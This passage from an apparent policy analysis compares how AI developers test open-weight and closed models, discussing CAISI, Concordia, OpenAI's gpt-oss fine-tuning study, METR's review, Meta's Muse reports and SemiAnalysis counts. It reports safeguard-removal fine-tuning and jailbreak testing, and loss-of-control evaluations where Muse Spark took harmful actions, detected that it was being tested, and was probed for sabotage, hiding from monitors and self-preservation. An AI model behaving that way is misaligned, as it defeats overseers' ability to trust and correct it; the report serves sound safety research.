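Both assessments appeared too late to affect the release of the weights. If CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 could guide a novice through making a virus, Zhipu could have withdrawn the model from its own service, but people would already have had copies for weeks. DeepSeek can use Concordia's findings to improve its filters and its next model, and it may well have used them in writing its risk policy, which came out eight days later. But DeepSeek can't change the August weights people have already downloaded.

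No one had a duty to run these tests. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 because it was probably the best open-weight model in the world, and the Waterloo researchers chose popular models. Outsiders might never test a less famous model. The closest thing to a legal duty is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers, but not people who download their models, to do risk assessment and adversarial testing for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, points out that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing V4 took, so outsiders could not tell whether the rule applied.

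A developer that relies on outside testers also has to learn what they find. According to Cheng, DeepSeek's new policy is to follow public reports and research about its released models and to accept reports of problems. This should help DeepSeek learn from outside tests, but only after release.

Outside testing is possible before an open release. Tencent, another Chinese developer, worked with the safety firms Fangcun and Alice to test its Hy4 model before release, as Stan reports. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and published the weights on 20 November with a safety evaluation card, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). A bad result could have led Tencent to withhold the weights, although the decision would still have been Tencent's.

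### The US government's review

A government review before release could make up for some of a developer's missing tests. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the US government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This review is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity.

The White House framework for testing AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for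 testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check the exact wording. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were largely missing from the group that saw a preview.

MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against possible export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with them that a ban would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't see that as a reason to exempt open models from review. He argues that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and nobody concludes from this that closed developers shouldn't have safeguards. He also notes that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after keeping version 1.1 closed, and thinks it makes no sense to test the newer version less strictly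 for that reason.

The exclusion is some of the best evidence that open release can reduce testing regardless of a developer's ties, since the same company can get a government test for a closed model but not for an open one. It also undermines the claim that others fill the gap, because the US government can test closed models while their developers can still change or withhold them, but it tests open-weight models after anyone can download them.

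The exclusion can explain little of the overall difference between developers. It dates from August 2026, while the thin records go back years. It also has no obvious effect on DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, since the reports describe a review aimed at leading American models.

### The case for wide access

Defenders of open release argue that many testers will find flaws that one company would miss. DeepSeek's policy similarly states, according to Cheng, that open weights increase transparency by letting outsiders inspect and verify how a model behaves. For example, outside testers at CAISI found that V4 had an eight-month lag, which corrected the impression given by DeepSeek's own figures.

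Suppose a developer's tests have a 50% chance of catching a given dangerous ability, and ten outside groups each have a 10% chance of catching it after release. If all these tests are independent, the chance that at least one outside group catches it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which is higher than the developer's chance. The chance that either the developer or an outside group catches it is about 83%.

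However, only the developer's tests can prevent the release, because outsiders test the model afterwards. The developer's tests have a 50% chance of stopping the dangerous model. The 65% is probably also too high, because researchers often use the same public benchmarks and would miss the same things.

Discovering a problem after release helps more with some problems than with others. If outsiders find that a model is easy to manipulate, the businesses using it can add filters or switch to a corrected version. But a corrected version doesn't help if they find that the model can help someone build a weapon, because anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old version. Wide access is therefore a good reason to expect better products and safety research, but a much weaker reason for a developer to skip a dangerous-capability test.

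Some tests have to happen downstream. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent has. A developer can't test every system that people will build on its weights. Downstream tests add to the developer's own tests but don't replace them.

### A coding sheet for comparing developers

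A comparative study should record each test separately, with the same details for every developer. The table lists the main outside tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way. "Refusals on" means the testers did not remove the safeguards trained into the weights.

| Model | Who tested | When | Domain | Safeguards | Published or claimed | Could it change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
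| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About a month after release | Hacking, biology refusals, hijacking of agents | Refusals on, no filters | Published | No |
| V4 Pro (April) | CAISI | April, published 1 May | Hacking, general ability | Refusals apparently on, no filters | Published | Apparently not |
| V4 Pro (version unclear) | FAR.AI | Before Concordia's report | Safeguards in high-risk areas | Refusals on, under attack | Published | No |
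| V4 Pro (version unclear) | Ubicloud | After release | Refusals, jailbreaks | Refusals on | Published | No |
| V4 Pro (August) | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | Published 104 days after release | Cyber, biological, chemical, manipulation, loss of control | Refusals on, with and without filters | Published | Not the weights, but the hosted service and later versions |

The same sheet should include the developer's own tests. CAISI found no results from Zhipu on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that Zhipu completed safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The "claimed" category is for cases like this, where a reader who has only that statement knows that tests took place but can't judge them.

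Credit should be assigned according to the last column. On the five-point yardstick for open-weight models, CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 would earn one point for testing with agent software and half a point each for refusals and jailbreaks, or two out of five. If an analyst added these points to Zhipu's record, its score would rise by 40 percentage points because of testing the US government did. A fairer method is to keep two scores. One would cover tests that the developer ran or commissioned in time to affect the release, and the other would cover everything anyone has learned about the model. Research on what makes developers test should use the first score.

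Commissioned tests create a further problem, because an evaluation contract with a safety group also counts as a tie to the safety community. When DeepSeek hired Concordia, for example, the same contract gave it both a tie and a test. A study that counts the contract as both will find a correlation between ties and testing even if ties have no influence. It should therefore count only ties that existed before the test, such as staff, founders and funders, and exclude the testing contract.

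### Why published results are a flawed measure

Outsiders mostly see the tests that developers publish, so a comparison of records measures two things at once:

share of releases with published tests = share tested × share of tests published

Suppose closed and open developers both test 80% of their models, but closed developers publish 90% of the results and open developers publish only 30%. An analyst would find published tests for 72% of closed releases and 24% of open ones. The gap of 48 percentage points would come entirely from differences in disclosure. The same problem affects any count of what Chinese developers publish.

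Release type could well influence what a developer publishes. A closed developer can announce that its model can give instructions for making a dangerous chemical and that its filters block such requests, and the announcement may impress customers. An open developer that published the same result would be drawing attention to a dangerous model that anyone can download. It could disclose that it ran the test and withhold the result, but it is easier to publish nothing and avoid the awkward questions that would follow.

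Anyone with enough hardware can check an open developer's figures, as CAISI did when it reproduced some of Zhipu's benchmark results. This should discourage exaggeration. The possibility of outside checks might also encourage an open developer to publish more, since outsiders may reveal the model's abilities anyway, or less, since it can leave the testing to them. Closed developers have hidden tests too. The US review operates under an unpublished framework, so its results may never become public.

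A developer's country is another confound, because a company may show its results only to officials. A study based on published results would miss DeepSeek's earlier risk evaluation, which the company did not disclose. Most of the open developers in this comparison are Chinese, so an analyst could easily mistake a national habit of private reporting for an effect of open release.

One partial solution is to treat the absence of published tests as missing information and calculate a range. If 3 of 10 open releases have published tests and nothing is known about the other 7, the testing rate is between 30% and 100%. If 8 of 10 closed releases have published tests, their rate is between 80% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so an analyst can't conclude from these figures alone that closed developers test more. The analyst could narrow the ranges by asking the developers directly, interviewing former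 employees, or looking for signs that a test happened, such as a contract with an evaluator or a delayed model. DeepSeek has promised that every future model card will name the domains it has tested, which should also make omissions from its cards easier to interpret.

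## Comparing one developer's open and closed models

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these problems. OpenAI's open and closed models come from the same country and the same management, and the same safety researchers can test both. If OpenAI tests its open models less than its closed ones, its location and its ties to the safety community can't be the reason.

If open release leads developers to test less, a company's open-weight models should have less testing on record than its closed ones. If ties matter and release strategy doesn't, OpenAI and Google should have extensive testing records for both kinds of model, and Alibaba should have sparse records for both. A company might also test both kinds equally thoroughly but choose different tests for each.

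### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They criticised earlier open releases for relying on refusal rates. They wanted to know how the modified model would compare with existing ones, and how much its dangerous skills would improve with further training.

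They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could collect specialist data but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. The work had two parts:

1. **Removing refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
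2. **Adding skill.** They made one version for biology, trained to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist data sets, and another for hacking, trained on 264 hacking puzzles.

They then checked whether either version reached "High", a threshold in OpenAI's risk framework. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High in biology. It had judged o3, another closed model, to be below the threshold, so o3 served as the main comparison.

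The table shows the biology version's results on OpenAI's four main tests. The expert scores come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
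| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answer) | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

On the first test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, although it was capable of scoring above the expert level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

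Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models. Their method probably exaggerated its lead, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with. The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing and were competitive with the fine-tuned model. A few weeks earlier, the same scores would have looked like a bigger advance.

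The hacking version improved very little. On professional-level puzzles, it scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. The browser hardly helped. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found useful information with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running out of time or giving up on a promising approach.

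An attacker can also try more than once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably be noticed when attacking a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both biology and hacking. The researchers cautioned that their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their agent software was basic. They also warned that a series of open releases creates a moving baseline.

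### Whether OpenAI tested gpt-oss less than its closed models

The closed o4-mini is a good comparison for gpt-oss because the two were about equally capable. On a set of PhD-level science questions, o4-mini scored 81.4% and the larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1%. OpenAI gave gpt-oss the standard tests of refusals and jailbreaks. When testers used known jailbreaks to ask for help with non-violent crime, gpt-oss gave safe answers 97.9% of the time and o4-mini 98.0%. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss in all three areas of its risk framework: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

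OpenAI did the worst-case fine-tuning in addition to all this. It had tried the method on o4-mini first, but apparently to prepare for the open release.

Gpt-oss scores at least four points on the five-point yardstick for open-weight models: one each for capability without safeguards, after further training and with tools, and half a point each for refusals and jailbreaks. The fifth point is debatable because the self-improvement tests measured skill at software engineering and AI research, which could help a model escape human control, but not whether gpt-oss would try to escape.

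OpenAI's open release led to an extra test and didn't obviously remove any relevant ones. This is strong evidence that a developer can release a model openly and still test it thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about the average open developer, since OpenAI had strong ties to the safety community, plenty of money and a reputation to protect.

### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They read details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, which had results for o4-mini but not for gpt-oss. They questioned the researchers in a one-hour meeting. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

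METR contributed to 17 recommendations and called 6 of them highly urgent. Several concerned the test of errors in published protocols. This was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so its result could determine whether a model counted as High. The table shows what OpenAI did about the six urgent recommendations.

| METR's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
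|---|---|
| Check that the protocol test is reliable | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models |
| Train the model on material more like that test | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show whether more computing time per question raises scores | Added graphs, which showed little gain |
| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Described the attacker's skills, data and budget |
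| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for "High", with reasons | Explained why it used the protocol test, but did not publish the criteria |

The last row shows METR's main criticism. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below the experts on several tests, but not how much higher it would have had to score to count as High. A company that wanted to release a model could, in principle, interpret a borderline result generously.

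OpenAI also rejected some advice. One reviewer wanted more elaborate agent software for every test, but OpenAI expected this to add little. Another suggestion was to drop the protocol test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

OpenAI considered only recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8.

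Despite these limits, the review came early enough to improve the tests and possibly affect the release.

### Meta before and after its move to closed models

Meta went from open to closed models and partly back within about two years. It published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as primarily an in-house tool, at least for now. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model. Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*.

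The testing record for Llama 3.1 is somewhat better than the one-sentence summary that *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) criticises. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes two experiments with people. In one, 62 volunteers attempted hacking tasks with and without the model. In the other, two-person teams spent six hours planning fictitious chemical or biological attacks, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either experiment. Such experiments measure a model's help to people more directly than an exam does, but Meta gave few details of the results of the chemical and biological experiment.

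Meta's model card for Llama 4 says that experts designed tests for chemical and biological risks. It also says that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it gives no scores for either area.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is far more detailed. It covers the three areas in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The table compares the published testing item by item.

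| Item | Llama 3.1 (open) | Llama 4 (open) | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open), model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Experiment with teams | Tests mentioned, no scores | About ten tests, plus tests of the hardest steps in an attack, with scores | Six tests with scores, plus a rating for the hardest steps |
| Cybersecurity | Experiment with volunteers, automated attack tests | Conclusion, no scores | Hacking puzzles, real flaws and multi-stage attacks, with scores | Rating inferred from Muse Spark |
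| Loss of control | None described | None described | Tests of sabotage, hiding from monitors and self-preservation | Rating inferred from Muse Spark |
| Version without refusals | Some refusals remained in cyber tests | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | None described | None described | Left out because users lack the weights | None described |

Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help with a chemical or biological attack, and rated it "high risk" before safeguards. It lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users. In one set of loss-of-control scenarios, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than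 any other model Apollo had examined. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

Meta also brought in the security company Irregular. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's tests of the model on network attacks, software flaws and evading detection, and reports that it has solid basic knowledge of the field.

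Meta kept up this level of testing for the next closed model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model scored 92.9% on a standard set of hacking puzzles, up from 65.4% for the first version, and that Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards. The rate of harmful actions in the loss-of-control scenarios fell from 47.7% to 1.1%.

Meta's release strategy clearly affected its choice of tests. Closed release removed one test, since Meta skipped worst-case fine-tuning for Muse Spark because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". Comparing only Llama 4 with Muse Spark could suggest that closing its models made Meta test more, but the last row of the table is evidence for a more limited effect.

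### What else changed at Meta

Several other things changed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and each could explain much of the improvement.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta reorganised its AI labs after critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. Fortune reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise some benchmark scores. This history gives Meta an unusually good reason to publish careful test reports.

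The contacts for Meta's Muse reports include Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li, who both co-wrote WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge that the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI and academic researchers. Meta now uses WMDP in its own testing. Meta's ties to the safety community therefore changed when it switched from open to closed models, which removes the main advantage of comparing models from the same company. People with links to that community took charge of testing at about the time that testing improved, as we would expect if such ties lead to better testing.

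Muse Spark matched leading closed models on many tests of biological knowledge. This capability gave Meta more reason to worry about it than about Llama 4, so Meta would probably have tested it more whether its weights were open or closed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a risk framework and to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new frontier models. It covers both open and closed models. European duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after Llama 4's release. Release strategy still matters in Europe. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's European filing for Muse Wonder would depend on whether it published the weights.

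Meta's move from Llama to Muse is weak evidence for the release explanation because these changes came so close together. Its return to open release is more useful because the new leadership and laws were already in place.

### Meta's return to open release

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. According to the model card in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy offered by Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, Meta didn't consider the model capable enough to fall under its risk framework but assessed it anyway. Glimmer scored below the much larger open-weight Kimi K3 on all six chemical and biological tests. Meta argued that it was therefore unlikely to enable new threats. Meta based this marginal-risk argument on measurements, at least for biology and chemistry.

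Meta inferred that Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower because Glimmer was broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had that rating. The inference is reasonable for hacking because Meta based Muse Spark's rating mainly on its limited ability, though Meta also counted its monitoring of users as additional protection, and Glimmer has no such monitoring. The inference is weaker for loss of control because a less capable model might resist shutdown just as often, although it would do less damage when it did.

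Meta tested Glimmer less than Muse Spark, as the release explanation predicts. But Meta gave Glimmer's lower capability as the reason, and it treated a closed variant of Muse Spark similarly. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers only a targeted selection of tests for that variant. Meta seems to test less when a model is close to, or weaker than, one it has already examined, whether or not it publishes the weights.

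Muse Spark Open, released in October, is a much better test because it is a large model, with 816 billion parameters according to Meta. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta rated both earlier versions high risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards were applied, and some of those safeguards, such as monitoring users, don't work on downloaded copies. PyTorch also says the release came with support for further training, so Meta's reason for leaving out worst-case fine-tuning no longer applies.

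To justify the release, Meta could show that version 1.2 knows less about weapons, that its safeguards survive retraining, or that other open models already offer as much help. The first two would require tests on modified copies. Meta's own figures give the third some support. Kimi K3 beat the first Muse Spark on three of the six biology and chemistry tests Meta gave both. In a separate set of tests on the hardest steps in an attack, an unnamed open-weight model scored 56.3% for biological threats, compared with Muse Spark's 50.0%, though it did worse on chemical ones.

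### Alibaba, Mistral and Google

Alibaba is the simplest case. Bowen and colleagues found only basic tests of safeguards for its open Qwen2.5 models, and Casper's review of Qwen3 found no tests of modified versions. Alibaba's 2025 launch announcements for the closed Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max covered performance and how to use the models, but included no dangerous-capability results. Alibaba therefore published little testing of either its open or its closed models. This counts against open release as the explanation, because the closed models should then have better records. The open Qwen3.8-Max and its closed successor, Qwen4-Max, now allow a sharper comparison. If open release is the explanation, the testing record should clearly improve with Qwen4-Max.

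Mistral's main models are open, but in 2025 it also sold closed ones. When it announced the closed Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it covered performance, price and business uses but reported no dangerous-capability tests. In June it released two versions of a reasoning model called Magistral, a smaller one with open weights and a larger closed one. The paper describing both reported no such tests for either. Because the two models came out together, this is an unusually clean comparison, and it also counts against the release explanation. Mistral has since published more for the open Mistral Large 4, including its refusal rates and security score, than it did for these earlier closed models. The release explanation predicts the reverse, although European law and more capable models may account for the improvement.

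The release explanation fits Google better. In November 2025, Google published a separate risk report for the closed Gemini 3 Pro, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The technical report for the open Gemma 3, released in March 2025, described little more than a test of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google explained that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a weaker one. But it had tested Gemma 2, also open, more widely in 2024, including for hacking and self-proliferation, so openness alone can't explain the lighter testing of Gemma 3. Google's argument about capability may also be weakening. In Meta's tests, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 50.6% on molecular biology, against 48.0% for the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 43.5% on virology, against 46.9%. It trailed by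 more than 10 points on knowledge of human pathogens and on protocols.

### Limits of comparing models within a company

Open models are often smaller than the same company's closed ones. Suppose a company fully tests every model that scores above 60 on some measure of general ability. If its closed models score 65 and 75 and its open ones 40 and 50, it will test all its closed models and none of its open ones, even though its rule doesn't depend on release strategy. Comparing models of similar ability avoids this problem, but gpt-oss and o4-mini are the only close match among the cases with substantial published testing.

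Company-wide policies can also hide an effect of open release. If a set of biology tests cost $5 million to develop and $100,000 to run on each additional model, OpenAI would pay only the $100,000 to test gpt-oss, because it had already developed such tests for its closed models. A company that had only ever released open models would have to pay the full cost, and might decide not to, especially if giving away weights left it with less revenue. The small difference between OpenAI's open and closed models would then understate how much an entirely open business model discourages testing.

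Test results can influence which models a developer opens. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned model had reached High, OpenAI might have kept gpt-oss closed, and it would then have appeared in this comparison as a well-tested closed model. Careful developers' open models will tend to have reassuring test results, partly because models with worrying results stay closed.

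| Comparison | Published testing | Bearing on the release explanation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss and o4-mini | Open model had an extra test and an outside review of the method | Strongly against the idea that openness must reduce testing | Tests already existed for closed models |
| Meta: Llama 4 and Muse Spark | Much more for the closed model | Weakly in favour | Leadership, ties, capability and law also changed |
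| Meta: Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark | Less for the open model | Weakly in favour | Glimmer is much smaller |
| Alibaba: Qwen and Max models, 2025 | Little for either | Against | Alibaba may have tested without publishing |
| Mistral: the two Magistral models | None for either | Against | Neither was among the most capable models of its time |
| Google: Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 Pro | Much less for the open model | Moderately in favour | Gemma is smaller, and Google cites capability |

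## Comparing developers that share a release model or a country

OpenAI could test gpt-oss with staff and methods it already had for its closed models. A company that has only ever published weights lacks those resources, so OpenAI's record is a poor guide to how DeepSeek or Mistral would behave. An analyst has to compare different companies to learn about them. If two companies share a release model, a difference in their testing must have a cause other than that model, and if they are in the same country, national law and disclosure habits are unlikely to explain the difference.

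### The four groups

The table sorts developers by ties and release model. A company that releases both kinds of model appears twice.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong ties** | Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) | OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma) |
| **Weak or moderate ties** | ByteDance (Doubao Seed), xAI (Grok), Alibaba (Qwen4-Max), Meta (Muse Wonder), Amazon (Nova) | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Mistral, MiniMax, StepFun, Tencent (Hy4), Alibaba (most Qwen models), Meta (Muse Spark Open), Amazon (Ergo) |

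The two mixed groups, developers with strong ties and open weights and developers with weak ties and closed models, contain fewer clear cases than they seem to. No developer with strong ties publishes the weights of its best models. gpt-oss and Gemma are side projects for companies that earn their money from closed models. Among the closed developers without strong ties, Alibaba has only recently withheld its flagship's weights, xAI's ties are moderate, and Meta and Amazon also publish some weights. Only ByteDance has both clearly weak ties and a long record of keeping its flagship models closed.

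Thinking Machines Lab might eventually fill the gap among open developers. Its founders include Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, and it has published an essay on how to release weights safely. If it releases the weights of its main models, its testing record will be unusually informative.

### What the scarcity does to an adjustment

Adjusting for release strategy requires both strong-tie and weak-tie developers within each release type, a condition Hernán and Robins call positivity. If no strong-tie developers release openly, the gap between the two groups can't be calculated for open releases.

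A simple regression will usually produce an estimate even when there is no data for one combination of ties and release model, because it assumes that ties make the same difference for open and closed releases. In Case C of the worked example, strong-tie developers test 90% of their closed releases, and weak-tie developers test 50% of their closed releases and 20% of their open ones. Without data on open releases by strong-tie developers, the regression would estimate their testing rate as 20% plus the 40-point gap for closed releases, or 60%. The true rate is 20%, because ties make no difference to open releases in Case C.

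One or two developers are too few to estimate a group's testing rate precisely. If OpenAI tests its open models thoroughly and Google tests its open models lightly, the estimated rate of thorough testing among strong-tie open developers is 50%. Even if the two observations are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 99%. Adding twenty more versions of Gemma wouldn't narrow it much, because how Google tests them would mostly depend on the same few decisions.

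An analyst should therefore count developers as well as releases, and repeat the calculation leaving out each developer in turn. If the estimated effect of ties disappears without gpt-oss, the estimate reflects only OpenAI.

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

The largest count of Chinese developers' published safety results comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes an October 2026 Reuters story, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found 31 models (3.6%) with a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. Only nine of the 857 (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch.

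SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure, but no matching result.

Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026) reports that the definition of a result covered specific results on harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks and privacy, among other subjects. A general statement that a developer had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count. So a chatbot's score on a privacy test would count, but a developer's claim to have completed a full set of biological tests would not.

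The nine companies are five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun) and four large firms (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu). The rates below are based on SemiAnalysis's figures.

| Developers | Releases | With a published result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Tencent and Baidu | 182 | 2 | 1.1% |
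| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The four large firms together published results for 11 of 540 releases, or 2.0%. The start-ups' rate was about three times as high.

The start-ups are also the more open group. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models throughout, and Interconnects ranked it first in 2025 among Chinese contributors to open AI. Zhipu also publishes the weights of its flagship models, and Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun turned to open release in 2025. Among the large firms, ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed, Baidu's models were closed until 2025, and Tencent has released some weights, including those of Hy4. If open release made developers publish less testing, the start-ups should have published testing at a lower rate than the large firms.

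Alibaba is hard to group with the other large firms because it published the weights of many Qwen models during the period. Stanford HAI describes these models as widely used by developers around the world. If Alibaba is counted in the open group, that group has 27 results for 555 releases (4.9%), compared with 4 for 302 (1.3%) at ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. The open group has the higher rate whichever way Alibaba is classified.

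### Why the count is weak evidence

The 857 releases are far from independent, because developers often release a model in several sizes and versions, and one document may report results for all of them. If the releases were independent, a gap as large as the one between start-ups and large firms would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. But if 14 of the start-ups' results came from a single report on 14 variants, leaving out those variants would give the start-ups 6 results for 303 releases, or 2.0%, the same as the large firms. A fairer count would treat each model family as one release.

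The firms' ages also complicate the comparison. Moonshot, DeepSeek and StepFun were founded in 2023, while Alibaba and Baidu were releasing models from the start of the period, when hardly anyone published safety results. The large firms may therefore have a lower rate partly because more of their releases date from those early years. The count also covers years when some of the start-ups still kept their models closed, so an analyst would need to know whether each of the 20 results came with an open or a closed model.

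Open developers also tend to publish more technical reports of every kind. Suppose start-ups publish a report for 60% of their releases and large firms for 20%, and one in ten reports from each group contains a safety result. The start-ups would then have safety results for 6% of their releases and the large firms for 2%, almost exactly the rates in the count. The difference would come from how often the companies publish reports, and the start-ups might be no more interested in safety than the large firms.

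Disclosure is also a poor measure of testing in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models in 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably ranked higher. ChinAI adds that CAICT reports most of its results anonymously, so officials may know a lot about a model for which SemiAnalysis found nothing.

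The most important limit is that most of the 31 results may have nothing to do with severe harm. Lianhe Zaobao reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer had yet published dangerous-capability results for a leading text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. On this stricter measure, start-ups and large firms both have a count of zero. The count of 31 is some evidence that openness doesn't reduce publication of safety results in general, but it can't show whether openness reduces dangerous-capability testing.

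The 3.6% rate also does not measure how far China trails the United States, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main models, but counting every small variant since 2021 would lower their rates too.

### Closed developers without strong ties

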